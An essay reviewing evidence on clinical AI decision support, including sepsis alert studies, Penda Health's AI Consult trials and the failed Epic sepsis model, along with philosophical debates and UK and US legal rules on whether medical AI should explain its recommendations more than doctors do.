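*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts and found that only three had measured effects on care or outcomes, rather than diagnostic accuracy alone. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others. Another, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared two emergency departments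 before and after they introduced an alert, and found that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points.

The fullest explanations came from AI Consult, a language-model assistant at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reviews it in the background and returns a colour, a written rationale and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and red triggers a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

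*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians with AI Consult, first in an introductory month and then after Penda began coaching them to use it.

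| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The raters judged the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the errors the tool appeared to prevent may therefore have been omissions from the notes rather than mistakes in care. Patients reported no clear difference. Among those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

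In the first month, clinicians already had the written reasons but seldom acted on them. They left a red alert unresolved in almost as many visits as colleagues who could not see the alerts (between 35% and 40%). Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among colleagues who could not see the alerts.

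Some clinicians probably never saw an alert in time to use it because responses were slow, so the results do not show that coaching mattered but reasons did not. The change in error rates is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in treatment errors between the two periods, and about 0.18 for diagnostic errors.

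A later trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients more closely. It randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of other patients.

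After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The unadjusted result favoured the other group, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Because its direction depends on the adjustment, the result is not strong evidence of benefit, although the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure. Experts reviewed 2,000 records and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

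Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. In the other 57.3%, they followed it in part, much like the intensive care clinicians who negotiated with a sepsis program. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in 28.4% of cases. Giving a written reason beside good advice did not prevent underreliance, but every clinician in the AI group could see the reasons, so underreliance might have been worse without them.

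### A sepsis model that failed

Hospitals in many countries used a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it independently. It identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Among 1,000 patients of whom 70 develop sepsis, a model with these rates would catch 23 cases, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

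According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the likely reason is that the model had largely learned to detect when a doctor was already worried. It reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers used data from the whole hospital stay, but only 63% when they used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to measure how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

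A faithful explanation might have exposed this fault if it had named the doctor's own actions. The doctor would learn nothing new from an alert that cited a blood culture ordered an hour earlier, and several such alerts would make the pattern obvious. But plausible medical reasons could hide the same fault. Doctors often measure lactate because they suspect sepsis, so a panel that listed "lactate" could suggest that the model was relying on the patient's physiology when it was partly relying on the decision to run the test.

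The model raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so explanations attached to its alerts could not have revealed these missed cases. Finding them requires listing every patient who developed sepsis and checking which ones the model flagged.

A local check of this kind would have exposed the poor sensitivity, but only if the hospital had scored the model using only the information available while a warning would still be useful. An analyst who scored it on complete hospital stays could have obtained something like the 87% and approved it. Once the check had exposed the problem, an explanation could help developers find out why the model failed and what to change.

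A model that passes testing at one hospital may still fail at another. In its Model Facts sheet, Duke tells new users to test Sepsis Watch on their own patients before using it. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

### Testing the explanation itself

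MASAI is good evidence that an AI system can help clinicians without giving them a faithful explanation of how it reached its answers. It does not show that explanations make no difference. Comparing systems that explain more with systems that explain less would not isolate the effect of explanations, because the systems in existing studies also differ in disease, users, accuracy and staffing. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that results for decision support differed clearly between AI built into clinical routines and AI that only issued passive alerts. Such a difference could easily hide the effect of a written explanation or be mistaken for it.

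The successes also come from advice that clinicians could check themselves, by looking at the marked spot or examining the patient. They provide little evidence about whether doctors need an explanation for a recommended dose, which is much harder to check.

No trial of a deployed AI system seems to have given all clinicians the same advice and randomly assigned only some of them to see the reasons for it. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) compared explained and unexplained advice, but its 32 physicians were reviewing charts rather than treating patients.

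The technical obstacles to a trial that hides only the AI's rationale look small. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes how hospitals can run rapid randomised trials of alert designs inside their record systems. Penda's software could already run the model without showing the clinician anything, and hiding only the rationale should not be much harder.

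Size is a bigger problem. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that AI Consult cut the share of visits with a treatment error by 7.2 percentage points, from about 57% to 49%. Suppose the written rationale was responsible for a quarter of that, or 1.8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.018² = 12,100 visits

The total of 24,200 is more than four times the number that physicians rated in the original study, and it would need to be even larger because visits to the same clinician resemble one another. A trial could reduce the work by counting unresolved red alerts, which the software records automatically. But fewer unresolved alerts would show only that the rationale made clinicians follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong.

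To detect overreliance, experts would have to identify the wrong advice, which is rare. Agweyu and colleagues' panel judged 4.2% of the red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 red alerts would yield about 420 bad ones, or 210 in each of two groups. A study of that size could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often clinicians in each group followed the bad alerts, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

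## Arguments over a stricter standard for AI than for clinicians

No trial has yet shown whether doctors treat patients better when software explains its recommendations, so people who want to require explanations rely largely on arguments, many of which compare software with doctors. A doctor who gives a septic patient 300 ml/h of fluid can usually explain why in a sentence, but the Plymouth study of GPs suggests that the explanation will be only partly accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether software that recommends the same dose should have to give a more accurate explanation.

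A stricter standard could require software to be more explainable than doctors, more accurate, or more closely monitored. A hospital could be strict about one of these and lenient about another. The breast screening software in the Swedish MASAI trial didn't explain its scores, but researchers tested its effect on more than 100,000 women, which nobody does for an individual radiologist. Most of the philosophical debate is about explanation, though some of the arguments better support monitoring.

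### The case for equal treatment

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the best-known case for equal treatment in order to reject it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.

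Hill takes the argument from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), whose *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* supports the first premise mainly with evidence about judges. Prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, even when they try hard to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so this part of the reasoning often goes unreviewed. The GPs' limited insight into their own decisions also supports the premise.

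The second premise depends on what people want from an explanation. Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision without any mention of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think software should offer the nearest equivalent, such as a list of the factors for and against a decision and the weight given to each. They support a legal right to an explanation but object to demands that go further. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this delayed the use of neural networks.

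The first premise is hard to assess as a general claim. Software is easier to test than a doctor, but nobody has compared the accuracy of software's explanations with that of doctors' explanations on the same cases.

The second premise does not follow from the first, even if the first is true. If two GPs cannot explain why they treat similar patients differently, that is a problem worth fixing, and it would be odd to accept it in software because doctors already have it. The remedy that Zerilli and colleagues propose also requires more than ordinary human reasons provide. Mary's explanation can satisfy a friend even if she has misjudged her own motives. A list of weights, however, is a claim about what produced the decision, and the GPs were often wrong when they made such claims. A program that reported its weights as inaccurately as the GPs did would mislead anyone who used the list to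 look for faults.

### The drug analogy

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They accept such drugs because trials show they work. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the equivalent position on AI the "Validation View". On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. Holm cites the philosopher Alex John London among those who make the comparison with drugs.

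Beyond precedent, the argument is that medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so a convincing explanation can be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive form of breast removal, because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If explanations are this unreliable, careful testing is a better reason to trust a treatment or a model than an explanation of how it works. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would then harm patients without benefiting them.

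Unlike drugs, models make predictions that depend on how hospitals already treat people. Researchers once trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and one predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

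Defenders of validation reply that hospitals should use a model only for the task it was tested on, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That would have prevented the harm, but somebody first has to notice that predicting deaths and choosing whom to admit are different tasks. The researchers noticed because the model consisted of rules they could read.

Accuracy also helps patients only if doctors act on it. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone and follow a model's advice in a fixed share of cases, whether or not it is right. Then

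accuracy of decisions = share followed × model's accuracy + (1 − share followed) × doctor's accuracy

In an invented example, doctors working alone are right 70% of the time. An opaque model that is right 90% of the time raises their accuracy to 78% if they follow it in 40% of cases. A readable model that is right 85% of the time raises it to 82% if they follow it in 80% of cases. The readable model loses this advantage if doctors follow both models equally often. Experiments give no firm answer about whether doctors would follow the readable model more often. Explanations made medical students follow advice more, but had no detectable effect on the doses that intensive care doctors chose.

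### False comfort from added explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to rules that would require post hoc explanations of black boxes, though they accept that models readable by design can be understood. Post hoc explanations produce what they call "ersatz understanding", because users feel that they understand the model when they have seen only an approximation of it. Changing a few pixels of a scan can also produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, investigators may have to piece together partial explanations of several black boxes in one product, which could hide the cause.

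Babic and colleagues propose that regulators ask for clinical trials in which the intended users work with higher-risk systems. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. This is a good suggestion because it lets doctors test the program on a small scale, as an engineer would. A doctor who deletes "heart failure" from the record and sees the recommended dose stay at 300 ml/h learns that the recommendation for this patient did not depend on that entry.

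They make an exception for rationing. If software decides which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

The case for validation depends on results rather than anyone's reasons, so evidence about how well doctors understand their own decisions does not weaken it. In practice, though, validation often happens too late or not at all. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when an independent test found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

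### Decisions shared with a patient

Holm thinks validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor knows that the system is reliable but cannot tell her why it ranked this operation above the alternatives. She may also have strong views about what she is willing to lose, and no prediction can decide that for her. Holm concludes that the doctor needs an explanation of why the system produced its answer.

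But the woman's question is mainly about the treatments. She needs to know what is likely to happen under each option and how certain anyone is, and her doctor could answer from clinical trials without knowing how the software ranked the options. A justification would be enough if it is true and she can challenge it, and a surgeon would often give her no more than that. She would need a faithful explanation if she suspected that something improper, such as her age or the cost of the alternatives, had affected the ranking.

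Holm also defends simplified explanations of black-box models by comparing them with the ideal gas law, which explains how gases behave although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know that the law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, whereas a doctor reading a simplified explanation usually does not know where it departs from the model.

### Responsibility for the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, respond to Zerilli and colleagues with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor sent an inaccurate signal. If we explain this the way we explained Mary's evening, the software "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct it. That explanation doesn't help someone trying to prevent another crash,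 who needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a stricter standard for AI as the default. They hold that decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as people can reasonably make them. Engineers can inspect and change the design of software, but nobody can yet trace a person's intentions to the wiring of their brain, let alone change that wiring. In their view, people are therefore more responsible for what software does than for what other people do. They allow exceptions, for instance where the stricter standard would block a powerful opaque model that could lead to a breakthrough.

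The crash is a good reason to give investigators access to the design, but not obviously a reason to give every user an explanation at the moment of decision. The fault behind the crash was also one that engineers could describe in a sentence. Engineers can inspect a neural network, but its millions of numbers do not show why it recommended 300 ml/h, so they usually have to change the inputs and run it again to find out.

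This argument requires a faithful account of the software, since a plausible but false account of the crash would have led engineers to look for the wrong fault. It does not depend on how well doctors or pilots understand their own reasoning, because Boeing's engineers would have needed the truth about the sensor even if every GP in Plymouth had described their prescribing perfectly.

### Reasons that the public could accept

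In 2021, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure made a political argument based on public reason, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this idea, those who exercise power over people should be able to give reasons that those people could accept as legitimate, even if they disagree with the decision. Maclure grants that individual humans often reason badly and cannot say how they reason. But institutions make up for this, because courts hear appeals and public bodies review decisions. No comparable process turns the layers of a neural network into reasons. Maclure therefore wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

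Comparing institutions is fairer than comparing one doctor with one model, and it makes the doctor's insight into their own reasoning less important. But these institutions mostly produce justifications. A panel reviewing a refused operation can decide whether the refusal was defensible without finding out the surgeon's actual reasons. An institution can defend its use of an opaque model in much the same way, by publishing the evidence that led it to adopt the model and giving patients a way to appeal. Critics of Maclure make a similar argument, and add that health systems already justify their use of drugs that nobody fully understands.

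This reply is convincing for approving a model and for most treatment decisions, but less so for rationing. If two patients need the last dialysis machine, the one who is refused it is entitled to know that the published rule decided the outcome, so the explanation has to be faithful. A committee of doctors allocating the machine should meet the same requirement, and judgment analysis of its past decisions would be one way to check whether it does.

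### Learning from a model's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, are more concerned with what doctors can learn than with what patients are owed. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment but a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, discovers that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

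If the model had been opaque and the doctor had known it was more accurate than she was, sticking to her own plan would probably have been worse for the patient, but following the model would have meant abandoning her judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues treat this as one reason to prefer transparent models, though greater accuracy could outweigh it. This reason counts for less in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to investigate.

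The doctor in the example did not strictly need a faithful explanation. A fact about the disease changed her mind, and she would have learned just as much from a separate program that mentioned the same fact, even if the model had never used it. Schaefer and Savulescu discussed such a program in earlier work with Muralidharan. The 2025 paper compares it to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision. Because the rhetorician can make a good case for anything, a good case is no evidence that the decision was right. A faithful explanation describes a process that has made accurate predictions before, which gives the doctor some reason to take even a surprising factor seriously.

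Faithfulness matters most when a model has found something that doctors do not know. Lim and colleagues cite work on cardiac arrest patients treated with a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, stood out in a model built to predict their outcomes, and researchers then included it in a new score for deciding who should receive the treatment. A program that based its justifications on accepted medicine might never have mentioned creatinine.

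This argument requires more of AI explanations than the other arguments for a stricter standard. Lim and colleagues count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and many current methods fail tests of this match. The argument also requires doctors to understand the explanations. In Jabbour's experiment, the heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs, and clinicians still followed the biased model. Lim and colleagues blame poor design and a lack of training. They may be right, but the experiment did not test whether better design or training would help. The creatinine example also suggests that researchers with data on many patients are better placed to learn from a model than a doctor treating one patient.

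### Rules of thumb

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, take a position between the two camps. An "absolute" view requires AI to be explainable regardless of how well doctors explain themselves. Kempt et al. prefer a "relative" view, which sets the requirement by comparison with other ways of making the same decision. Doctors under pressure use heuristics, rules of thumb that leave out some of the available information, and medicine accepts this because the results are usually good. Kempt et al. therefore consider it unfair to compare software with an ideal diagnosis that doctors rarely achieve.

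Kempt and colleagues still think that AI should meet a higher standard than doctors, because of responsibility. A doctor chooses a heuristic, can drop it when it seems to be failing, and can answer for that choice, but cannot so easily set aside an AI system that supplies the data for the diagnosis. They would deal with this mainly before the system reaches the clinic, through certification, in which experts test it and examine how it works. Doctors and patients would then receive something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, covering how reliable the system is and what can go wrong.

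The contrast between heuristics that doctors choose and a machine imposed on them is weaker than it looks. Kempt and colleagues expect doctors to know which heuristics they use and to explain them on request. But many of the Plymouth GPs said that family history mattered a great deal when it had barely affected their prescribing. Doctors who do not realise they are giving a risk factor little weight have not chosen to do so, and cannot take responsibility for it in the way Kempt and colleagues describe.

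Doctors also often opt out of AI advice. Clinicians in the Nairobi clinics fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts that experts reviewed. The argument applies better to software that acts before the doctor does. In the Swedish trial, the AI score determined whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram, so second radiologists could not reject the AI's advice about mammograms they never received.

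### Questioning and liability

Colleagues can question a doctor, and a court can hold the doctor liable. Some people conclude that software, which cannot be punished, should have to be more transparent to compensate. Zerilli and colleagues disagree, arguing that penalties exist because people's motives can lead them astray. Software has no motives, so in their view penalties only offset a weakness that machines don't have. They overlook the companies that build and sell the software, which have a strong motive to exaggerate how well it works.

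Questioning a doctor can improve later decisions even if the answers are unfaithful to the doctor's original reasoning. Suppose a consultant asks the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia whether 300 ml/h is safe for her heart. The doctor then has to justify that rate or reduce it, whatever the original reason for choosing it.

People who give reasons are also under some pressure to live up to them. Lim and colleagues quote the philosopher Uwe Peters, who thinks we are often right to assume that people who give reasons regulate their own behaviour. He worries that software could exploit this assumption by producing similar-sounding reasons. If doctors did adjust their conduct to match their reasons, that would justify treating their explanations more leniently than a program's. The Plymouth results suggest they do so only partly, since the GPs' prescribing did not follow their stated policies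 very closely.

Language models can now answer questions too. Zohny, in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, describes AMIE, a Google system that writes out its reasoning and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. In a study with simulated patients, reviewers judged that 89% to 93% of its treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of primary care physicians' recommendations. Zohny warns that the written reasoning, like a doctor's, may be a story composed after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to the citations. A doctor can check whether a cited guideline supports the recommendation, however the model arrived at it. But guidelines do not fit every patient, so a recommendation can be wrong even when the guideline supports it.

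### One model in many hospitals

A faulty model can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of those patients. If both simply follow the same model, which also misses 10%, they will miss the same patients, and the figure stays at 10%. The real difference is smaller because doctors share textbooks and find the same cases hard, but a second opinion still protects patients less when both doctors follow the same model.

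Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions, such as a supreme court's, also affect millions of people. They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. This principle supports a stricter standard for widely used models, because far more is at stake with a model used in 500 hospitals than with one doctor. A fairer human comparison would be a national treatment guideline, which also affects patients across a country. Doctors expect a guideline committee to publish its evidence and revise its advice when new trials appear, even though nobody knows exactly what swayed each member.

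Wide use also makes a model easier to monitor. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations rises from 5% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, reviewers would need about

n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / 0.05² = 185 cases

A doctor who makes two decisions of a particular kind each week would need almost two years to make 200. A model that advises 100 such doctors would make 200 recommendations within a week, although someone would still have to work out which were wrong. Close monitoring is therefore more valuable and more practical for a model than for a doctor. This is a good argument for treating AI more strictly, and it does not require the model to explain anything.

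### When lower accuracy might be acceptable

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that medical AI can be acceptable even if it is less accurate than the doctors it replaces, because it may be cheaper or faster. They cite an estimate that automated screening for diabetic eye disease could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050. A health service could spend such savings on other patients, and a large enough benefit to them would outweigh a slightly higher rate of mistakes. Mainz and colleagues accept that some trade-offs would be wrong on many moral views, such as missing more stomach cancers to treat broken ankles a little better.

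Their argument about speed uses an invented example in which doctors and an AI system look for sepsis in 100 patients. It describes all 100 as having sepsis, which would make false alarms impossible, so the table assumes that only some of them have it.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients classified correctly | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths because nobody detected the sepsis | 5 | 10 |
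| Deaths because detection came too late | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI makes twice as many mistakes, but five fewer patients die because it raises the alarm hours earlier. This result assumes that early detection prevents all ten deaths from delay. If it prevented only half, the AI group would also have 15 deaths. Mainz and colleagues also assume that fluids and antibiotics have no significant side effects for individual patients, which is too optimistic for someone with heart failure.

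They deliberately consider AI that decides alone. With decision support, doctors can later catch some of the patients the AI missed, so the useful comparison is between doctors with the software and doctors without it. A tool less accurate than a doctor can still help if it finds some patients earlier, provided that its false alarms and false reassurance do not do more harm than good. The only way to know is to measure what happens to patients, so a hospital that accepts lower accuracy in return for speed has even more reason to monitor the results.

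### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People may expect more explanation from software partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors. In 2021, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, so participants had probably overestimated their understanding of the doctor more. In further experiments, people felt they understood doctors better than algorithms, and this made them less willing to use an algorithm. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing.

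Bonezzi and colleagues found a similar illusion in 2022. They suggest that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does the same, but are slower to assume that software does. Emma Young (2022), writing on the British Psychological Society's website, describes the puzzle behind the research as why people worry about opaque algorithms when judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The experiments fit the suspicion in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people expect too much of AI because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

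These findings help explain why a double standard exists, but they do not show whether it is right, because people can hold a correct view for a bad reason. Someone who wants AI to explain itself only because doctors seem easy to understand should reconsider in light of the Plymouth evidence. That evidence does not address concerns about one faulty model being used in 500 hospitals, or about who gets the last dialysis machine. Someone who learns that doctors are opaque could also respond by demanding more explanation from doctors rather than less from software.

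The brief explanations in Cadario's experiments made people more willing to use an algorithm by making them feel they understood it. An unfaithful explanation could produce the same feeling, so a company trying to win over patients would have little commercial reason to check whether its explanations were faithful.

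## What regulators and courts require

Lawmakers have had to write rules for clinical software while philosophers still disagree about explanation. A rule can require a faithful explanation of each decision, information about the model as a whole, a person who can overrule it, or proof that it performs well. A program could meet the last three requirements and still give misleading reasons for every answer. Doctors' legal duties to give reasons are much older, and they concern the causes of decisions less than one might expect.

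### What the law asks of doctors

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her baby's shoulders had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because she thought that most women told of it would ask for a caesarean section, and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left the boy with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

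This duty covers risks and options. A doctor who recommends surgery has to describe the alternatives fairly, but does not have to say what actually led her to recommend it. The Plymouth GPs who overstated the role of family history would not have breached *Montgomery*, as long as their patients knew the risks of the drug and the alternatives to it.

In negligence cases, courts examine the reasons given for a doctor's decision. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, doctors are not negligent if they act as a responsible body of their colleagues would have acted. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the expert opinion supporting the doctor must have a logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion.

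This standard requires a justification for the decision, but the justification doesn't have to come from the doctor. Experts usually supply it years later, and the doctor may have acted for different reasons. In *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council* (2000), a case about window locks, a majority in the Court of Appeal was willing to protect a defendant who had never weighed the risks, if a competent professional who did weigh them could have made the same choice.

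In *Bolitho*, the court also relied on a doctor's self-knowledge. A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him. The doctor testified that she would not have arranged one even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. The family therefore had to prove that leaving out the tube would have been negligent, and they failed. The doctor's testimony was harder to check than the GPs' unreliable accounts of decisions they had just made, because it described a decision she never made.

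Record-keeping rules require less. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, requires clear and accurate notes of relevant findings, decisions, treatments and the information shared with the patient. Its consent guidance adds that good records will help doctors explain and justify their decisions later. But nobody routinely checks whether the recorded findings caused the decision, and Berdahl and colleagues' comparison suggests that some recorded examinations may not have happened.

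Discrimination law tests whether a stated reason was the actual cause of a decision, unlike consent law, negligence law and the rules on records. The Equality Act 2010 covers health services, and a court applying it must decide whether a provider treated someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), an employment case under an earlier statute, the House of Lords held that unconscious motives count. A surgeon who sincerely cites frailty could therefore lose if the evidence shows that he refused an operation because the patient was a woman. Courts rarely have 130 comparable decisions by one surgeon, so they mostly infer the cause from how he treated other patients and weak points in his account.

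California requires doctors to tell patients about research or financial interests that may affect their judgment, whether or not those interests changed the treatment. The state's Supreme Court set out this rule in *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), where a doctor had used a patient's cells to develop a commercially valuable cell line without telling him.

### The US exemption for advice that a doctor can review

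In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In December 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
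2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, software that analyzes X-rays, mammograms or skin photographs remains a device, however well it explains its output. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on the four criteria, treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyzes patterns is a device. Software that advises patients or their carers also remains a device.

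The fourth criterion concerns explanation. For a product to meet it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs with instructions on how to obtain them. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. For the individual patient, the output should include relevant facts and known gaps, such as a missing or unexpected value. These recommendations apply whether or not the software is proprietary, and developers should put the information that matters most to the decision first.

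Most of this is disclosure about the model. The agency comes closer to asking for an explanation of an individual recommendation when it advises that clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. It suggests usability testing in some cases, which can show whether clinicians understand the displayed reasons, but it describes no test of whether those reasons produced the recommendation.

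The hypothetical sepsis program would not qualify for the exemption, because its developer had not disclosed that the referring ward affected the dose, but someone would have to rerun the program to discover this. Exempt software does not go through FDA review before sale, so the developer, who has a commercial interest in the answer, is the first to decide whether it qualifies. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in another way.

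### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also quote Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The guidance contains little specifically about AI, but it includes AI and machine learning among the methods developers should summarise.

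Under the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, exempt software could offer only a list of options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA still reads the third criterion as excluding a specific output or directive, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all four criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

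A promise not to enforce is weaker than an exemption because the agency can withdraw it. The condition that no alternative exists is also hard to apply, since software that gives a wrong diagnosis may also wrongly indicate that there is no alternative. Still, little evidence supported the old preference for lists, and in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came in a list.

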